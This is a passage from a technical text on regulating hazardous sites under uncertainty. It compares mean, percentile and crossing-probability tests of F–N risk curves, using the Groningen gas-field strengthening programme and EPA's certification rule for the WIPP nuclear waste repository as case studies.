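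The ceiling of 3.9 has a practical use. If the frequencies are lognormal, a site whose mean is below about a quarter of the limit passes the 95th percentile test whatever its error factor. A regulator who wants that much caution could therefore divide the limit by four and go on using means. (Without any assumption about the shape, the ceiling is 20, because no more than a twentieth of the probability can lie at or above twenty times the mean.)

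### Reasons to demand high confidence

The best argument for a high percentile is that it limits wrong approvals. An official who approves a hundred sites, each with an error factor of 10 and a mean exactly at the limit, should expect about 24 of them to have a true frequency over the limit. A 95th percentile test would keep the expected number to five or fewer at any given N. The difference matters if the limit is a promise to each neighbour, or if closing a site later is much harder than refusing it now, but it doesn't matter to somebody who counts only next year's expected deaths.

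Testing a high percentile also gives operators an incentive to reduce uncertainty. Cutting the error factor from 10 to 3 raises the highest median that passes from 0.10 to 0.33 of the limit, more than a threefold increase. Under the mean test, the same reduction raises it from 0.375 to 0.80, a little over twofold. The operator usually has the best access to the data, so it makes sense that the operator should bear the consequences of missing data. But the incentive is reversed for the least understood hazards. A study that narrowed the error factor from 100 to 15 and left the mean unchanged would almost double the 95th percentile, so an operator who had narrowly passed might prefer not to commission it.

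A percentile written into a rule also has the advantage of being visible, because everyone can see that the regulator asked for, say, 95 per cent confidence and can argue for 80 instead. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013), a review of how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handles uncertainty, noted that decision analysts object to standard safety factors because these factors contain judgements by people who do not make the regulatory decision. Its alternative was to carry whole probability distributions through the calculation and let the decision-maker choose explicitly how much risk to tolerate.

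### Stacked caution and misplaced priorities

Analysts often build the caution into the inputs, where it is less visible. In *The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 attack on American cancer regulation, Nichols and Zeckhauser described how the EPA chose the higher estimate at one step after another. Some of its calculations assumed a person who spent a whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. Each choice looked prudent by itself, but the errors multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the analyst uses twice the expected value of each, the result is 32 times the expected risk.

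By the same arithmetic, a curve built from 95th percentile inputs differs from a 95th percentile curve. Suppose the frequency of scenario A is the product of five independent, equally uncertain lognormal factors, with a combined error factor of 10. Each factor then has an error factor of about 2.8. Multiplying the five 95th percentiles gives 172 times the median, whereas the 95th percentile of the product is 10 times the median. An analyst who multiplied them would report 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, 52 times the Dutch limit, and might call it a 95 per cent estimate. On the analyst's own distributions, the chance that the true frequency is at least that high is about 1 in 8,500.

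The Institute of Medicine accepted that cautious assumptions can compound but found it unclear how extensive the problem is in practice. It cited work by Alison Cullen, who found the effect dramatic in some cases and slight in others. An analyst who carries the full distributions through the calculation and reads off the 95th percentile at the end avoids this compounding altogether.

The charge of distorted priorities is harder to answer. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagined a substance A that is twice as dangerous as substance B. If analysts overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B appears two and a half times as dangerous as A. Regulators then restrict B, and if the two are substitutes, people switch to A. Using the same percentile for every site does not prevent this, because the ratio of the 95th percentile to the mean varies with the error factor. Inspectors who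 rank sites by their 95th percentiles will put some well-understood dangerous sites below poorly understood safer ones. The Institute of Medicine likewise warned that decisions based on the tail of a distribution usually allocate scarce resources badly and may make people cynical about regulation.

Another of the two economists' examples shows how much the result can depend on the percentile chosen. Chemical A gives a person a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer for each year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5 per cent chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk from B is 1 in 20,000, half that from A, so anybody who has to take one of them should take B. Someone judging by the upper bound would pick A. Someone using a strict 95th percentile rule would pick B, but for a bad reason, since B's 95th percentile is zero only because the cut-off falls just short of the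 96th, where the risk is 1 in 1,000.

Nichols and Zeckhauser also rejected the defence that people are risk-averse. In the chemical example a person either gets cancer or does not, so only the probability counts. If society minds some deaths more than others, they argued, policy-makers should give those deaths more weight and leave the risk estimate unchanged. On an F–N diagram the slope of the limit line already gives extra weight to deaths in large accidents. A regulator who justifies a high percentile by the public's dread of disasters therefore counts that dread twice. This objection does not apply to the concern about wrong approvals, which is about errors in the estimate rather than the size of the accident.

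They recommended the expected value instead, but conceded that it was a long-term goal. At some steps, such as extrapolating from mice to people, nobody could judge the probabilities objectively, so analysts would have to ask experts for subjective ones. A percentile needs the same judgements. Unlike the mean, the 95th percentile doesn't depend on how bad the worst 5 per cent of values are, but for a given median it rises in direct proportion to the error factor an analyst assigns. If two consultancies agree on the median but assign error factors of 5 and 20, their 95th percentiles will differ fourfold.

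Historical records may not settle such a dispute. In the 1970s and 1980s, the US Army Corps of Engineers estimated that a Category 4 hurricane would reach New Orleans once in 100 years, although two hurricanes of Category 3 or higher had struck nearby in the previous two decades. The Institute of Medicine's review pointed out that a forecast like this can be bad because the distribution is wrong or because conditions have changed since the records began, and that in practice it may be impossible to tell which.

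### The houses above the Groningen gas field

Dutch authorities faced this choice in the province of Groningen, where gas extraction causes earthquakes. The case concerns individual rather than societal risk, so each building has a single number instead of an F–N curve. That number is the yearly probability that a person in or near the building dies because it collapses or parts of it fall. The limit is 10⁻⁵ per year, which the cabinet adopted in 2015 on the advice of the Meijdam committee. Existing buildings could remain between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ for five years while the authorities arranged to strengthen them.

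NAM, the company that extracted gas from the Groningen field, calculated the risk with a chain of eight models, from the geology of the field to the chance that a collapsing wall kills somebody. Its *Technical Addendum to the Winningsplan Groningen 2016* (2016) used the mean as the main measure of the risk to people indoors.

The Dutch mines regulator, SodM, used two statistics. In SodM's *Gevolgen voor de veiligheidsrisico's en versterkingsopgave* (2018), its advice to the minister after the government decided to end extraction by 2030, the regulator tested buildings against the norm with the expected value, as Dutch flood policy does. But it used the 90th percentile, or P90, to decide how many buildings to strengthen. The choice made a large difference to the numbers:

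| Calculation | Buildings above 10⁻⁵ on the expected value | Buildings above 10⁻⁵ on the P90 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | About 2,300 | Not given |
| 2016 | About 100 | About 800 |
| November 2017 | About 2,800 | About 10,000 |
| June 2018, for the year 2019 | About 1,500 | About 7,200 |

SodM gave several reasons for the margin. NAM's calculation left out known uncertainties by using a single version of each of the first three models and excluding rival earthquake models known to give clearly different forecasts. The results also swung from one version to the next for reasons unrelated to the amount of gas extracted, so a house near the norm could be safe one year and unsafe the next. SodM thought residents who had waited for years deserved a lasting answer. Finally, the country's highest administrative court had accepted in 2017 that the minister could rely on such uncertain calculations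 if, for example, he used margins or a worst case.

Three professors whom the minister had asked for advice disagreed. The Hooglerarenpanel's *Eerste advies panel van hoogleraren over risicobeleid en veiligheidsmaatregelen geïnduceerd aardbevingsrisico* (2018) advised against adding "an arbitrary margin" such as a P90 to the best estimate, because a correct risk calculation already includes the uncertainties. The professors also denied that a margin would protect residents from changing verdicts, since next year's calculation would change even with the same margin. The table supports them on this point, as the number of buildings caught by the P90 rose from about 800 to about 10,000 between 2016 and 2017.

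All sides accepted that a complete probabilistic analysis needs no surcharge. They disagreed only about what to do while the analysis was incomplete, when it was unclear whether the models overstated or understated the risk. SodM took early work by TNO, a Dutch research organisation, as a sign that NAM's models might understate the risk, but TNO itself advised that NAM's forecast of falling risk was plausible and in parts possibly too cautious.

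The P90 was an odd way to allow for missing uncertainties, because it reflects only those in the models. SodM reported that the P90 was 25 times the P10. For a lognormal risk, that puts the P90 at 2.3 times the mean, which is about the highest ratio a lognormal distribution allows. If NAM had added the missing uncertainties without changing the mean, the margin would therefore have shrunk. SodM conceded that the size of the margin had no scientific basis and was a practical and administrative choice. As a check, it counted the buildings whose expected risk exceeded 4 × 10⁻⁶, in line with the Dutch practice of reinforcing dikes before they reach the norm. It found about 5,700 buildings for 2018, against 5,725 using the P90. The P90 test was in effect a mean test with a limit 2.5 times stricter, which would have been easier to explain.

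Groningen also provides a real example of cautious assumptions stacked on one another, in engineers' separate assessments of individual houses. The Hooglerarenpanel found such assumptions in the earthquake forecasts, in the 2015 building guideline and in the work of consultants who feared liability. In one of its illustrations, floor beams in a type of house rest on the wall for 5 centimetres on average, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. The inspector cannot see the end of the beam without breaking open the wall, and so assumes 1 centimetre. The panel estimated that the 2015 guideline alone had inflated the number of failing houses at least tenfold.

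The queue for strengthening looked much as Nichols and Zeckhauser would have predicted. According to the Mijnraad (2018), the council that advises the minister on mining, 2,214 of the 3,219 buildings in the three groups already scheduled for work met the norm even at the P90. About 1,000 of the roughly 1,500 buildings that failed on the expected value were in none of these groups. Caution was one cause, but the authorities had also worked area by area from an outdated map of the earthquake threat. Capacity was scarce, with about 600 buildings finished by mid-2018, so unnecessary work delayed the strengthening of buildings that needed it.

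The Mijnraad called the margin subjective but understandable for the time being, and proposed using both statistics. It said the 1,500 buildings that failed on the expected value should be strengthened first, starting with the most dangerous, and that strengthening them was not negotiable. Owners of the other 5,700 or so would be told what the uncertainty margin meant and then choose whether to have their buildings strengthened. In the longer run, NAM should include the missing uncertainties so that the margin could be dropped. The middle category was difficult to explain to the public. For example, DutchNews (2018) described these 5,700 homes as "high risk" but within the safety level.

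The government kept both statistics. A ministerial text in the Staatscourant (2019), the Dutch official gazette, defined buildings with an "elevated risk" by the expected value, and those with a "slightly elevated risk" by whether 90 per cent of the calculated risks met the norm. Strengthening the buildings has taken far longer than the five years first allowed. SodM's *Advies Staatstoezicht op de Mijnen 2026* (2026) still called for speed for the owners who were waiting, a few months after another earthquake near Zeerijp.

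## The probability that the true curve crosses the line

In Groningen each building had a single risk figure, so its 90th percentile was unambiguous. A percentile F–N curve treats each number of deaths separately, but a site breaks the criterion if its true curve is above the limit line at any of them. To find how likely that is, the analyst has to check whether each possible curve exceeds the line anywhere. The share of the curve family that does so is the crossing probability. A site passes if this probability is no higher than a threshold the regulator has fixed in advance, such as 5 per cent.

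If the criterion has only one point, like HSE's original figure for accidents that kill 50 people or more, testing the probability that the true curve crosses the line is the same as a percentile test. The two tests differ when the limit applies at several numbers of deaths.

### Two-level simulation

Analysts estimate the crossing probability with one simulation loop inside another. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, considered this perhaps the most powerful way of handling uncertainty, because it keeps chance and ignorance apart. Applied to a limit line, it works as follows:

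1. In the outer loop, draw one value for each quantity the analyst doesn't know, such as the failure rate of a type of valve.
2. In the inner loop, hold those values fixed and let chance vary the wind, the time of day and so on, several thousand times. The results make up one F–N curve.
3. Calculate the curve's intolerability ratio. If it is above 1, record a crossing.
4. Go back to the outer loop and repeat. The number of crossings divided by the number of curves estimates the crossing probability.

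Ten thousand draws in each of the two nested loops require a hundred million runs of the model. With an event tree, the analyst can avoid most of these runs by adding up the branch probabilities instead of sampling the branches. On the worked site, the inner loop reduces to adding two frequencies.

Estimating the crossing probability takes more outer-loop draws than showing the spread of the curves. In one of his examples, on gas concentrations, Abrahamsson drew 40 curves. That is plenty to show the spread, but if the true crossing probability were 5 per cent, a sample of 40 would contain no crossing curves about one time in eight. With 10,000 curves, the estimate would usually be within half a percentage point of the true value.

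Too few draws in the inner loop cause a different error. The right-hand end of each curve is then estimated from only a handful of simulated disasters, so it is too high in some curves and too low in others. These errors don't cancel because the ratio uses only the highest point, so the simulation tends to produce too many crossings.

Every ratio is worth saving, not just the count. Evans and Høj interpret the ratio as the factor by which the whole line would have to move up for the curve just to touch it. The sorted ratios therefore give the crossing probability for every line parallel to the official one, and a regulator considering doubling C can see the effect without another simulation.

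### Shared and unrelated errors on the worked site

At each of its two steps, the worked site has a median frequency of 0.3 times the Dutch limit and an error factor of 10. The chance that the true frequency exceeds the limit at a given step is

1 − Φ(ln(1/0.3)/1.40) = 1 − Φ(0.86) ≈ 19.5 per cent

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (This ignores the small contribution of scenario B to the frequency of 10 or more deaths.)

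If one unknown leak rate drives both frequencies, they are either both too high or both acceptable, so the probability that the curve crosses the line somewhere is 19.5 per cent, the same as at each step. If the errors are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.805², or about 35 per cent, and nearly nine in ten of the curves that cross exceed the line at only one step.

| | Errors fully shared | Errors unrelated |
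|---|---|---|
| Curves above the line somewhere | 19.5% | 35% |
| Curves above the line at both steps | 19.5% | 4% |
| Average intolerability ratio | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| 95th percentile of the ratio | 3.0 | 4.6 |

The site fails a 5 per cent test either way. To pass, the operator would have to divide both frequencies by 3 in the first case and by 4.6 in the second.

These figures also show that a percentile curve can understate the probability of crossing the line. The site's 80th percentile curve passes at both steps, but with unrelated errors over a third of the family crosses the line, more than the fifth that the percentile might suggest. If a 95th percentile curve just touches the line at two steps with unrelated errors, the probability of crossing is almost 10 per cent, and with ten such steps it is 40 per cent. The probability is seldom that high for real curves, because the frequency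 of 10 or more deaths includes all the larger accidents and so shares some of their errors.

The mean curve can be more misleading still. At any N, a curve's frequency divided by the limit is no larger than that curve's own ratio, which is the largest such value. This remains true after averaging over the family, so

max over N of E[F(N)]/L(N) ≤ E[max over N of F(N)/L(N)]

where E is the average over the family and L(N) is the limit. The left side is the mean curve's ratio and the right side is the average of the ratios. They are equal if every curve has its worst point at the same N, as happens here when the errors are shared. With unrelated errors the left side is smaller, which is why the worked site passes at 0.81 on the mean curve but fails at 1.34 on the average ratio.

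### Choosing the dependence

Unlike the mean test, this calculation requires information about shared errors, and the analyst usually has little. If the logarithms of the two frequencies have a correlation of 0.5, the crossing probability is about 31 per cent, and at 0.9 it is about 24 per cent. Without any assumption about dependence, the analyst can say only that the probability lies between 19.5 and 39 per cent. The upper figure applies if the two frequencies are never both above the line.

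In a case study of an ammonia store, Abrahamsson ranked the uncertain inputs to the risk from one type of tank release, 300 metres downwind. The frequency of the release had a rank regression coefficient of 0.96 in absolute value, and no other input exceeded 0.16. When frequencies dominate this much, a crossing probability for the whole store would depend largely on whether an analyst who is wrong about the frequency of tank failures is also wrong about the frequency of pipe failures.

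An analyst can't settle the matter by choosing the "cautious" assumption, because assuming independence between the two steps of the curve raises the chance of a crossing, while assuming it within one frequency lowers that chance. Abrahamsson warned that assuming independence without justification can make the spread too narrow. Suppose the frequency of scenario A is the product of a leak rate and the probability that an alarm fails, both equally uncertain. If the two errors are independent, the combined error factor is 10 and the chance of exceeding the limit is 19.5 per cent. If they are fully shared, the spread is wider and the chance rises to 27 per cent.

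The same distinction appears in work on road tunnels. Rossi, Lombardi and Di Mascio (2018), in *Consistency and Stability of Risk Indicators*, pointed out that an error in the frequency of the initiating accident moves the whole curve up or down by the same percentage. Errors in the event tree change the curve's shape. A coarse tree, which lumps many outcomes together, tends to make the curve too high on the left and too low on the right. Rossi and colleagues considered the shape so unstable that they advised against using an F–N criterion to judge a single tunnel.

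At the worked site, scenario B kills exactly 100 people. Suppose that it really kills 180 when the wind blows towards the town and 20 otherwise, with equal probability. The average is still 100, but the median frequency of 180 deaths is now 49 per cent of the Dutch limit there, and the chance of exceeding the limit because of B rises from 19.5 to 30 per cent, although the analyst has learned nothing new about how often tanks fail. Crossing probabilities are therefore comparable between sites only if the analysts have divided up the accidents in similar detail. The same is true of the other tests that use the line, but a steep line makes the problem worse.

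### The permitted share and the size of the exceedance

This test is the closest of the tests to the criterion as written. If the curve must lie below the line at every N, the crossing probability is the probability that the site breaks the rule. The test also limits wrong approvals across all values of N together, whereas a percentile test limits them only at each N separately.

The permitted share, say 5 per cent, still has to be justified. One way is to compare the harm of wrongly approving a site with the harm of wrongly refusing one. If wrong approval is nineteen times as bad, the expected losses are equal when the crossing probability is 1 in 20. A regulator who thinks the ratio is nearer to four should permit 20 per cent, and the worked site would then pass or fail depending on whether its errors are shared. Any permitted share implies such a ratio, though few regulators would want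 to defend either of these in public.

That calculation treats all wrong approvals as equally bad, which is the test's most serious weakness. A 5 per cent crossing test would refuse a site with a 20 per cent chance that its curve is 10 per cent above the line, but approve one with a 2 per cent chance that its curve is a hundred times above it.

A test weighted by the size of the exceedance avoids this. For each curve, the analyst takes the intolerability ratio minus 1, or zero if the curve complies, and averages the results:

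average excess = E[max(v − 1, 0)]

The average excess is 0.02 for the first of the two sites and 1.98 for the second, so the weighted test now ranks them sensibly. For the worked site it is 0.37 with shared errors and 0.71 with unrelated ones. A site whose curve was known to lie at exactly 81 per cent of the limit would have the same mean-curve ratio as the worked site, but an average excess of zero. Unlike the mean curve, the weighted test therefore separates well-understood sites from poorly understood ones.

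The weighting makes the result depend on extreme values again, as in the mean test. With shared errors, the highest 1 per cent of curves account for more than a third of the worked site's average excess. The regulator would also have to choose a permitted average excess, which is even harder to explain to a neighbour than a permitted probability. A simpler compromise is to limit the share of curves above a higher line as well, for instance by allowing at most 5 per cent above the limit and at most 0.1 per cent above ten times the limit. The worked site would fail this second condition too, because between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent of its curves are that high.

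### Requiring every curve to comply

The strictest version permits no curve to cross the line. The regulator no longer has to choose an allowable share, but the result then depends on how many curves the analyst decides to draw. A lognormal frequency has no upper limit, so if the simulation runs long enough, some curve will cross any line. The table gives the chance that a site passes when the analyst draws the curves at random.

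| True crossing probability | 100 curves | 300 curves | 1,000 curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 0.6% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

A site with a crossing probability of 0.1 per cent would probably pass if tested with 300 curves, the number analysts drew for the New Mexico waste repository, and probably fail with 1,000. An operator who understood this would draw as few curves as the rule allowed. If the rule fixes the number of curves, it effectively sets a permitted share of crossing curves, though without a sharp cutoff. With 59 curves, for example, a site with a 5 per cent crossing probability passes slightly less than one time in twenty, and a site with a 1.2 per cent probability passes about half the time.

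Analysts often cut off the input distributions to exclude absurd values, and the verdict then depends on where they cut. A much safer site than the one in the worked example might have medians at a twentieth of the Dutch limit and the same error factor of 10. If the analyst cuts both frequencies at their 95th percentiles, the highest possible curve reaches about half the limit, so every curve complies, however many the analyst draws. If the cut is at the 99th percentiles, the highest possible curve is 30 per cent over the limit.

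Such cuts can vary widely within one study. Morales Torres, Escuder Bueno and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with epistemic uncertainty in risk-informed decision making for dam safety management*, examined four concrete dams in Spain that might slide on their foundations. For each dam they drew 1,000 fragility curves, which give the chance of failure at each water level. The uncertain inputs included the average friction angle of the foundation, whose range was limited. At Dam A, a well-understood structure, the limits are four standard deviations from the mean. At Dam B, where knowledge of the foundation is poorest, they are only about one standard deviation from the mean, and about 30 per cent of an uncut normal distribution would lie outside them. These limits may be physically sensible, and the study did not use them to test compliance. But under an every-curve rule, Dam B would benefit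 from the tightest cut.

Morales Torres and colleagues found that their results, which were averaged over all the curves, were stable with more than 500 curves. The highest curve in a sample never stabilises in this way, because each further draw can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

Interval analysis is the extreme form of the every-curve idea. The analyst gives each input a lowest and a highest value and calculates the extremes of the result, without using probabilities. In Abrahamsson's ammonia example, the concentration 300 metres from a tank release in one class of weather could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 45,300 milligrams per cubic metre. The upper bound, which requires the slowest wind, the largest hole and the highest discharge coefficient at once, is nearly four times the 95th percentile from the Monte Carlo simulation. Abrahamsson also noted the paradox that the analyst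 claims not to know a quantity but to know its bounds exactly.

Such strictness is still useful for screening, because a site whose worst conceivable curve lies under the line needs no further analysis of dependence or permitted shares. The worked site nearly meets this condition for the extended British line, with a crossing probability of about 1 in 60,000.

### Families of curves in published studies

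Published crossing probabilities for real plants, tunnels or dams are hard to find, although many analysts have run the simulations needed to calculate them. Abrahamsson plotted F–N curves for one patch of land beside the ammonia store as a single best-estimate curve, as percentile curves and as interval bounds that spanned several orders of magnitude. He did not count how many curves crossed a limit, but he insisted that nobody can properly apply a risk criterion before agreeing whether it refers to the best estimate or to some other part of the distribution. Frantzich (1998), in *Uncertainty and Risk Analysis in Fire Safety Engineering*, presented F–N curves for building fires as statistical distributions, and Meng and Qu (2011), in *A probabilistic quantitative risk assessment model for fire in road tunnels*, expressed societal risk in percentiles.

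Percentile curves are preferred partly for their legibility. The National Research Council's *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996), a review of the New Mexico repository, recommended them because a plot of the whole family of curves is crowded and hard to read. But readers cannot recover the crossing probability from percentiles taken at each N. They can only tell that it is at least the largest chance of exceeding the limit at any single N and at most the sum of the chances at all the steps. An analyst who has already run the simulation could print the exact figure beside the plot with almost no extra work.

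The Spanish dam study used its families of curves for a different purpose, which may be more practical for an owner with a limited budget. Morales Torres and colleagues ranked 20 possible safety measures by cost-effectiveness, first with average values and then for each of the 1,000 sets of curves. They used an index to measure how closely the rankings agreed, with 100 per cent meaning an identical order. The index averaged 99 per cent for the measures at Dam A and 80 per cent at Dam B, so better knowledge of the foundation could change the priorities at B but hardly at A. For all four dams together it was 87 per cent, and halving the standard deviations of the uncertain foundation properties raised it by about 4 points. The index shows where a survey is likely to change what the owner does next, but not whether a dam complies with a limit line.

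## A rule written for curve families: the US nuclear waste repository in New Mexico

American law states how to judge a family of curves for one hazardous site, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) near Carlsbad, New Mexico. At WIPP the US Department of Energy (DOE) buries waste from the production of nuclear weapons, mostly rags, tools and sludge contaminated with plutonium, in a bed of salt about 650 metres below the surface. A 1992 Act of Congress barred DOE from disposing of any waste there until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certified that the site would meet federal limits on leakage over 10,000 years. EPA then wrote a rule for this one repository that specifies how many curves DOE must calculate and which summary of them must stay within the limits.

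### Limits at two points

A WIPP curve is a CCDF like the F–N curve, but it shows radioactivity released instead of deaths. The horizontal axis shows the total released during the 10,000 years, and the vertical axis shows the probability of exceeding it. Leaks in the years 3000 and 9000 are added together, whereas in an F–N curve each accident is counted separately.

EPA's 1998 review of DOE's curves, *CARD 34 Results of Performance Assessments*, explains the unit. Each radioactive isotope has a release limit proportional to the amount of waste in the repository. The analyst divides the quantity of each isotope that escapes by its limit and adds the fractions, and a total of 1 is one normalised release unit. For plutonium and americium, the limit is 100 curies (a measure of radioactivity) for every million curies of long-lived waste. If only these elements escaped, one unit would be one ten-thousandth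 of the inventory, or 344 curies on DOE's estimate of what WIPP would hold.

Section 191.13 of the federal regulations, *Containment requirements* (2013), requires the probability of exceeding one unit to be less than 1 in 10 and the probability of exceeding ten units to be less than 1 in 1,000. A release ten times as large must be a hundred times less likely, the same steepness as the Dutch line. But EPA set no limits between the two points. A curve could stay at 9 per cent from one unit to just short of ten and still comply, although a straight line through the two limits on logarithmic axes would allow only about 1 per cent at three units.

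### How many curves are enough

EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Re-Certification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996) contains the rule for judging the family of curves in section 194.34, which has six paragraphs.

| Paragraph | What DOE must do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Present the results as CCDFs that cover all significant processes and events |
| (b) | Document a probability distribution for every uncertain parameter |
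| (c) | Draw random samples from the entire range of each distribution |
| (d) | Calculate enough curves that, at one and ten units, the highest exceeds the 99th percentile of all possible curves with at least 95 per cent probability |
| (e) | Display the full range of curves |
| (f) | Show with at least 95 per cent statistical confidence that the mean of all possible curves meets the limits |

Only paragraph (f) compares anything with the limits. Paragraph (d) mentions the highest curve, but only to fix the size of the sample. At a given release, a randomly drawn curve has a 0.99 chance of lying below the 99th percentile. If the draws are independent, the chance that all n curves lie below it is 0.99ⁿ, so the required number follows from

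1 − 0.99ⁿ = 0.95

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

DOE and EPA rounded this to 298. With 298 curves the probability is 94.996 per cent, and 299 are needed to exceed 95 per cent, but DOE calculated 300, so the rounding made no difference.

According to EPA's *Response to Comments Document for 40 CFR Part 194* (1996), DOE and its contractor, Sandia National Laboratories, had proposed a weaker condition: the 90th percentile with 90 per cent confidence. The same formula then gives just 22 curves. EPA kept its figures because it wanted pessimistic curves as well as optimistic ones to contribute to the mean. If one curve in a hundred shows a large release, a sample of 22 will contain none of those curves about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for a sample of 300.

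The highest curve does not have to comply, so DOE had no reason to keep the sample small, as it would have if every curve had to pass. The display requirement in paragraph (e) works similarly. In *Criteria for the Certification and Determination of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1995), the proposal that preceded the final rule, EPA said it would look at how many curves broke the limits to gain insight into the site's performance, but it did not say what share of curves could do so.

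### The curves in the 1996 application

DOE ran a two-level simulation of the kind Abrahamsson recommended. The outer loop drew values for 57 parameters describing the repository and the surrounding rock, such as the permeability of the sealed shafts. For each set of values, the inner loop produced one curve from 10,000 simulated futures, each a 10,000-year history of people drilling into the site. The simulation randomly chose when and where each borehole was drilled, which waste containers it hit and whether it continued into a pocket of pressurised brine.

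DOE repeated this for three separate sets of 100 curves. Within each set it used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of every parameter into 100 slices of equal probability and draws from each slice once. The draws in a set are therefore not independent, although the calculation of 298 assumes they are. EPA accepted the number anyway, because the method covers the range of each parameter better than simple random sampling. EPA also checked the result by fitting a standard distribution to the 300 values at several releases, and the fitted 99th percentiles were close to those of the sample.

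| Release in normalised units | 99th percentile of the 300 curves | Highest of the 300 curves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.907 | 0.936 |
| 0.1 | 0.533 | 0.610 |
| 0.2 | 0.057 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | Below 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

At a release of one unit, the highest curve was at 0.0002, against a limit of 0.1. Even under the least favourable set of parameter values, only 2 of the 10,000 futures exceeded the permitted release. The repository would therefore have passed at that point even if the test had required all 300 curves to comply.

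The margin looks smaller when measured by release instead of probability. The highest curve falls so steeply that it reaches a probability of 0.1 at a release of a little under 0.2 units. It would therefore have touched the limit if DOE's models had understated every release by a factor of about five and a half, even though its probability at one unit was 500 times lower than the limit. The release margin is still comfortable, and it is more useful than the probability margin to someone who doubts the models of salt, brine and plutonium chemistry, because errors in those models mainly change the size of a release.

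All 300 curves are zero at ten units only because none of the 10,000 futures behind each curve produced so large a release. EPA pointed out that the simulation cannot resolve probabilities below 1 in 10,000 and that averaging such zeros may give spurious results. It relied instead on the shape of the curves. The probability of exceeding ten units can't be higher than the probability of exceeding one, and every curve had already fallen well below 0.001 before ten units. Paragraph (d) can't be checked directly at ten units, because the highest curve and the 99th percentile are both recorded as zero there.

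### What the 95 per cent confidence covers

The 95 per cent confidence required by paragraph (f) concerns only the error that comes from calculating a limited number of curves. The paragraph does not require 95 per cent confidence that WIPP itself will stay within the limits, which would resemble a 95th percentile test.

The mean in the rule is the average over all the curves that DOE's probability distributions could produce, of which there are infinitely many. DOE has a sample of 300, and a different 300 would give a slightly different average. In its 1995 proposal, EPA explained the requirement as a matter of repeating the calculation: if DOE generated an entirely new set of curves, the mean should still comply. For a large number n of independent curves, the upper confidence limit on the mean is approximately

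upper limit = sample mean + 1.645 × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the curves at the release in question. As n grows, the last term shrinks towards zero. The spread of the family, s, stays the same, because it expresses what nobody knows about the site.

In a hypothetical repository, 80% of the curves give a probability of 0.01 of exceeding one unit, and the other 20% give 0.2, which is twice the limit. The mean probability is 0.048 and the standard deviation is 0.076.

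| Curves calculated | Upper 95 per cent limit on the mean | Probability that the true curve is above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.061 | 20% |
| 300 | 0.055 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.049 | 20% |

This repository would satisfy paragraph (f) with any of these samples, and drawing more curves would make its case look stronger. But the analyst's figures give a one-in-five chance that the true probability is double the limit. The repository would therefore fail a 95th percentile test, however many curves the analyst drew.

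DOE could not use the formula above directly because the curves within each set were not independent. Instead, it treated the means of the three sets as three separate measurements and calculated the confidence limit from the differences between them. With only three measurements, the multiplier is 2.92 instead of 1.645. The result hardly mattered at WIPP because the mean and its upper limit were both too low for the simulation to resolve.

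Some commenters made a different mistake and thought that paragraph (d) required the 99th percentile curve to comply. EPA replied that DOE did not have to calculate that curve or compare it with the limits. Both misreadings take a statement about the quality of a simulation to be about the safety of a repository. Someone who reads only that a site meets its standard "with 95 per cent confidence" cannot tell which is meant.

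The confidence limit also doesn't allow for mistakes in the probability distributions themselves. EPA's review shows how much these can matter. The agency reviewed the records for about 1,600 parameters, questioned 58 of them and still had concerns about 24 after DOE supplied more evidence. It therefore made DOE repeat the whole calculation in 1997 with values chosen by EPA and corrected computer codes. About 99 per cent of the curves had been too low to resolve at one unit in the original run, but EPA could say this only of "over 90 percent" in the repeat. Releases were slightly higher, but the mean curve remained more than a factor of ten below the limits.

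Adding more curves to the first run could not have revealed this shift, because they would all have come from the distributions that EPA disputed. The second run was therefore better evidence of compliance than the statistical confidence in the first, although it tested only one alternative set of values within the same models.

### Why EPA chose the mean

In its 1995 proposal, EPA compared the mean, the median and other percentiles. It preferred the mean because the mean takes every curve into account, from the best case to the worst. It thought the median less suitable because a minority of curves could lie far above the limits without affecting it. EPA also thought that percentiles at or below the 50th would not give enough confidence that the public was safe, and that it would be "extremely difficult to justify any specific higher value".

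The New Mexico Attorney General's office still argued for a higher value. In one submission it asked for compliance at the 85th to 90th percentile, and in another it proposed testing a 95th percentile curve in addition to the mean. A local group, the Southwest Research and Information Center, feared that DOE could lower the mean by producing many curves from optimistic assumptions.

EPA answered that drawing from the full range of every parameter would prevent DOE from selecting favourable values. That is true only if the ranges are sound, so the better safeguard was the agency's power to replace them, as it did for the 24 parameters. EPA also argued that the mean was suitable because DOE's preliminary families included some very high curves but no equally extreme low ones.

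At one unit, the mean of the 1996 curves was a stricter test than the Attorney General's 95th percentile. About 99 per cent of the curves were zero there, so the 95th percentile was zero, while the few non-zero curves kept the mean slightly above zero. The zeros stand in for small probabilities, so the true order is less certain. The mean also exceeds the 95th percentile for lognormal frequencies with a very wide spread.

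The mean test is also strict at ten units, where the limit is 0.001. In a family of 300 curves, a single curve with a probability of 0.3 would bring the mean to the limit even if the other 299 were at zero. But at one unit, nearly a tenth of the curves could give a probability of 1 before the mean failed. Commenters who considered the mean lenient were therefore right about moderate releases but not about the largest ones.

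Another of EPA's reasons was that analysts can calculate the mean more precisely than a percentile. For a lognormal quantity, this is true of the 95th percentile only up to an error factor of about 13. With a wider spread, the mean is harder to estimate. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, which limits this problem at WIPP but does not remove it.

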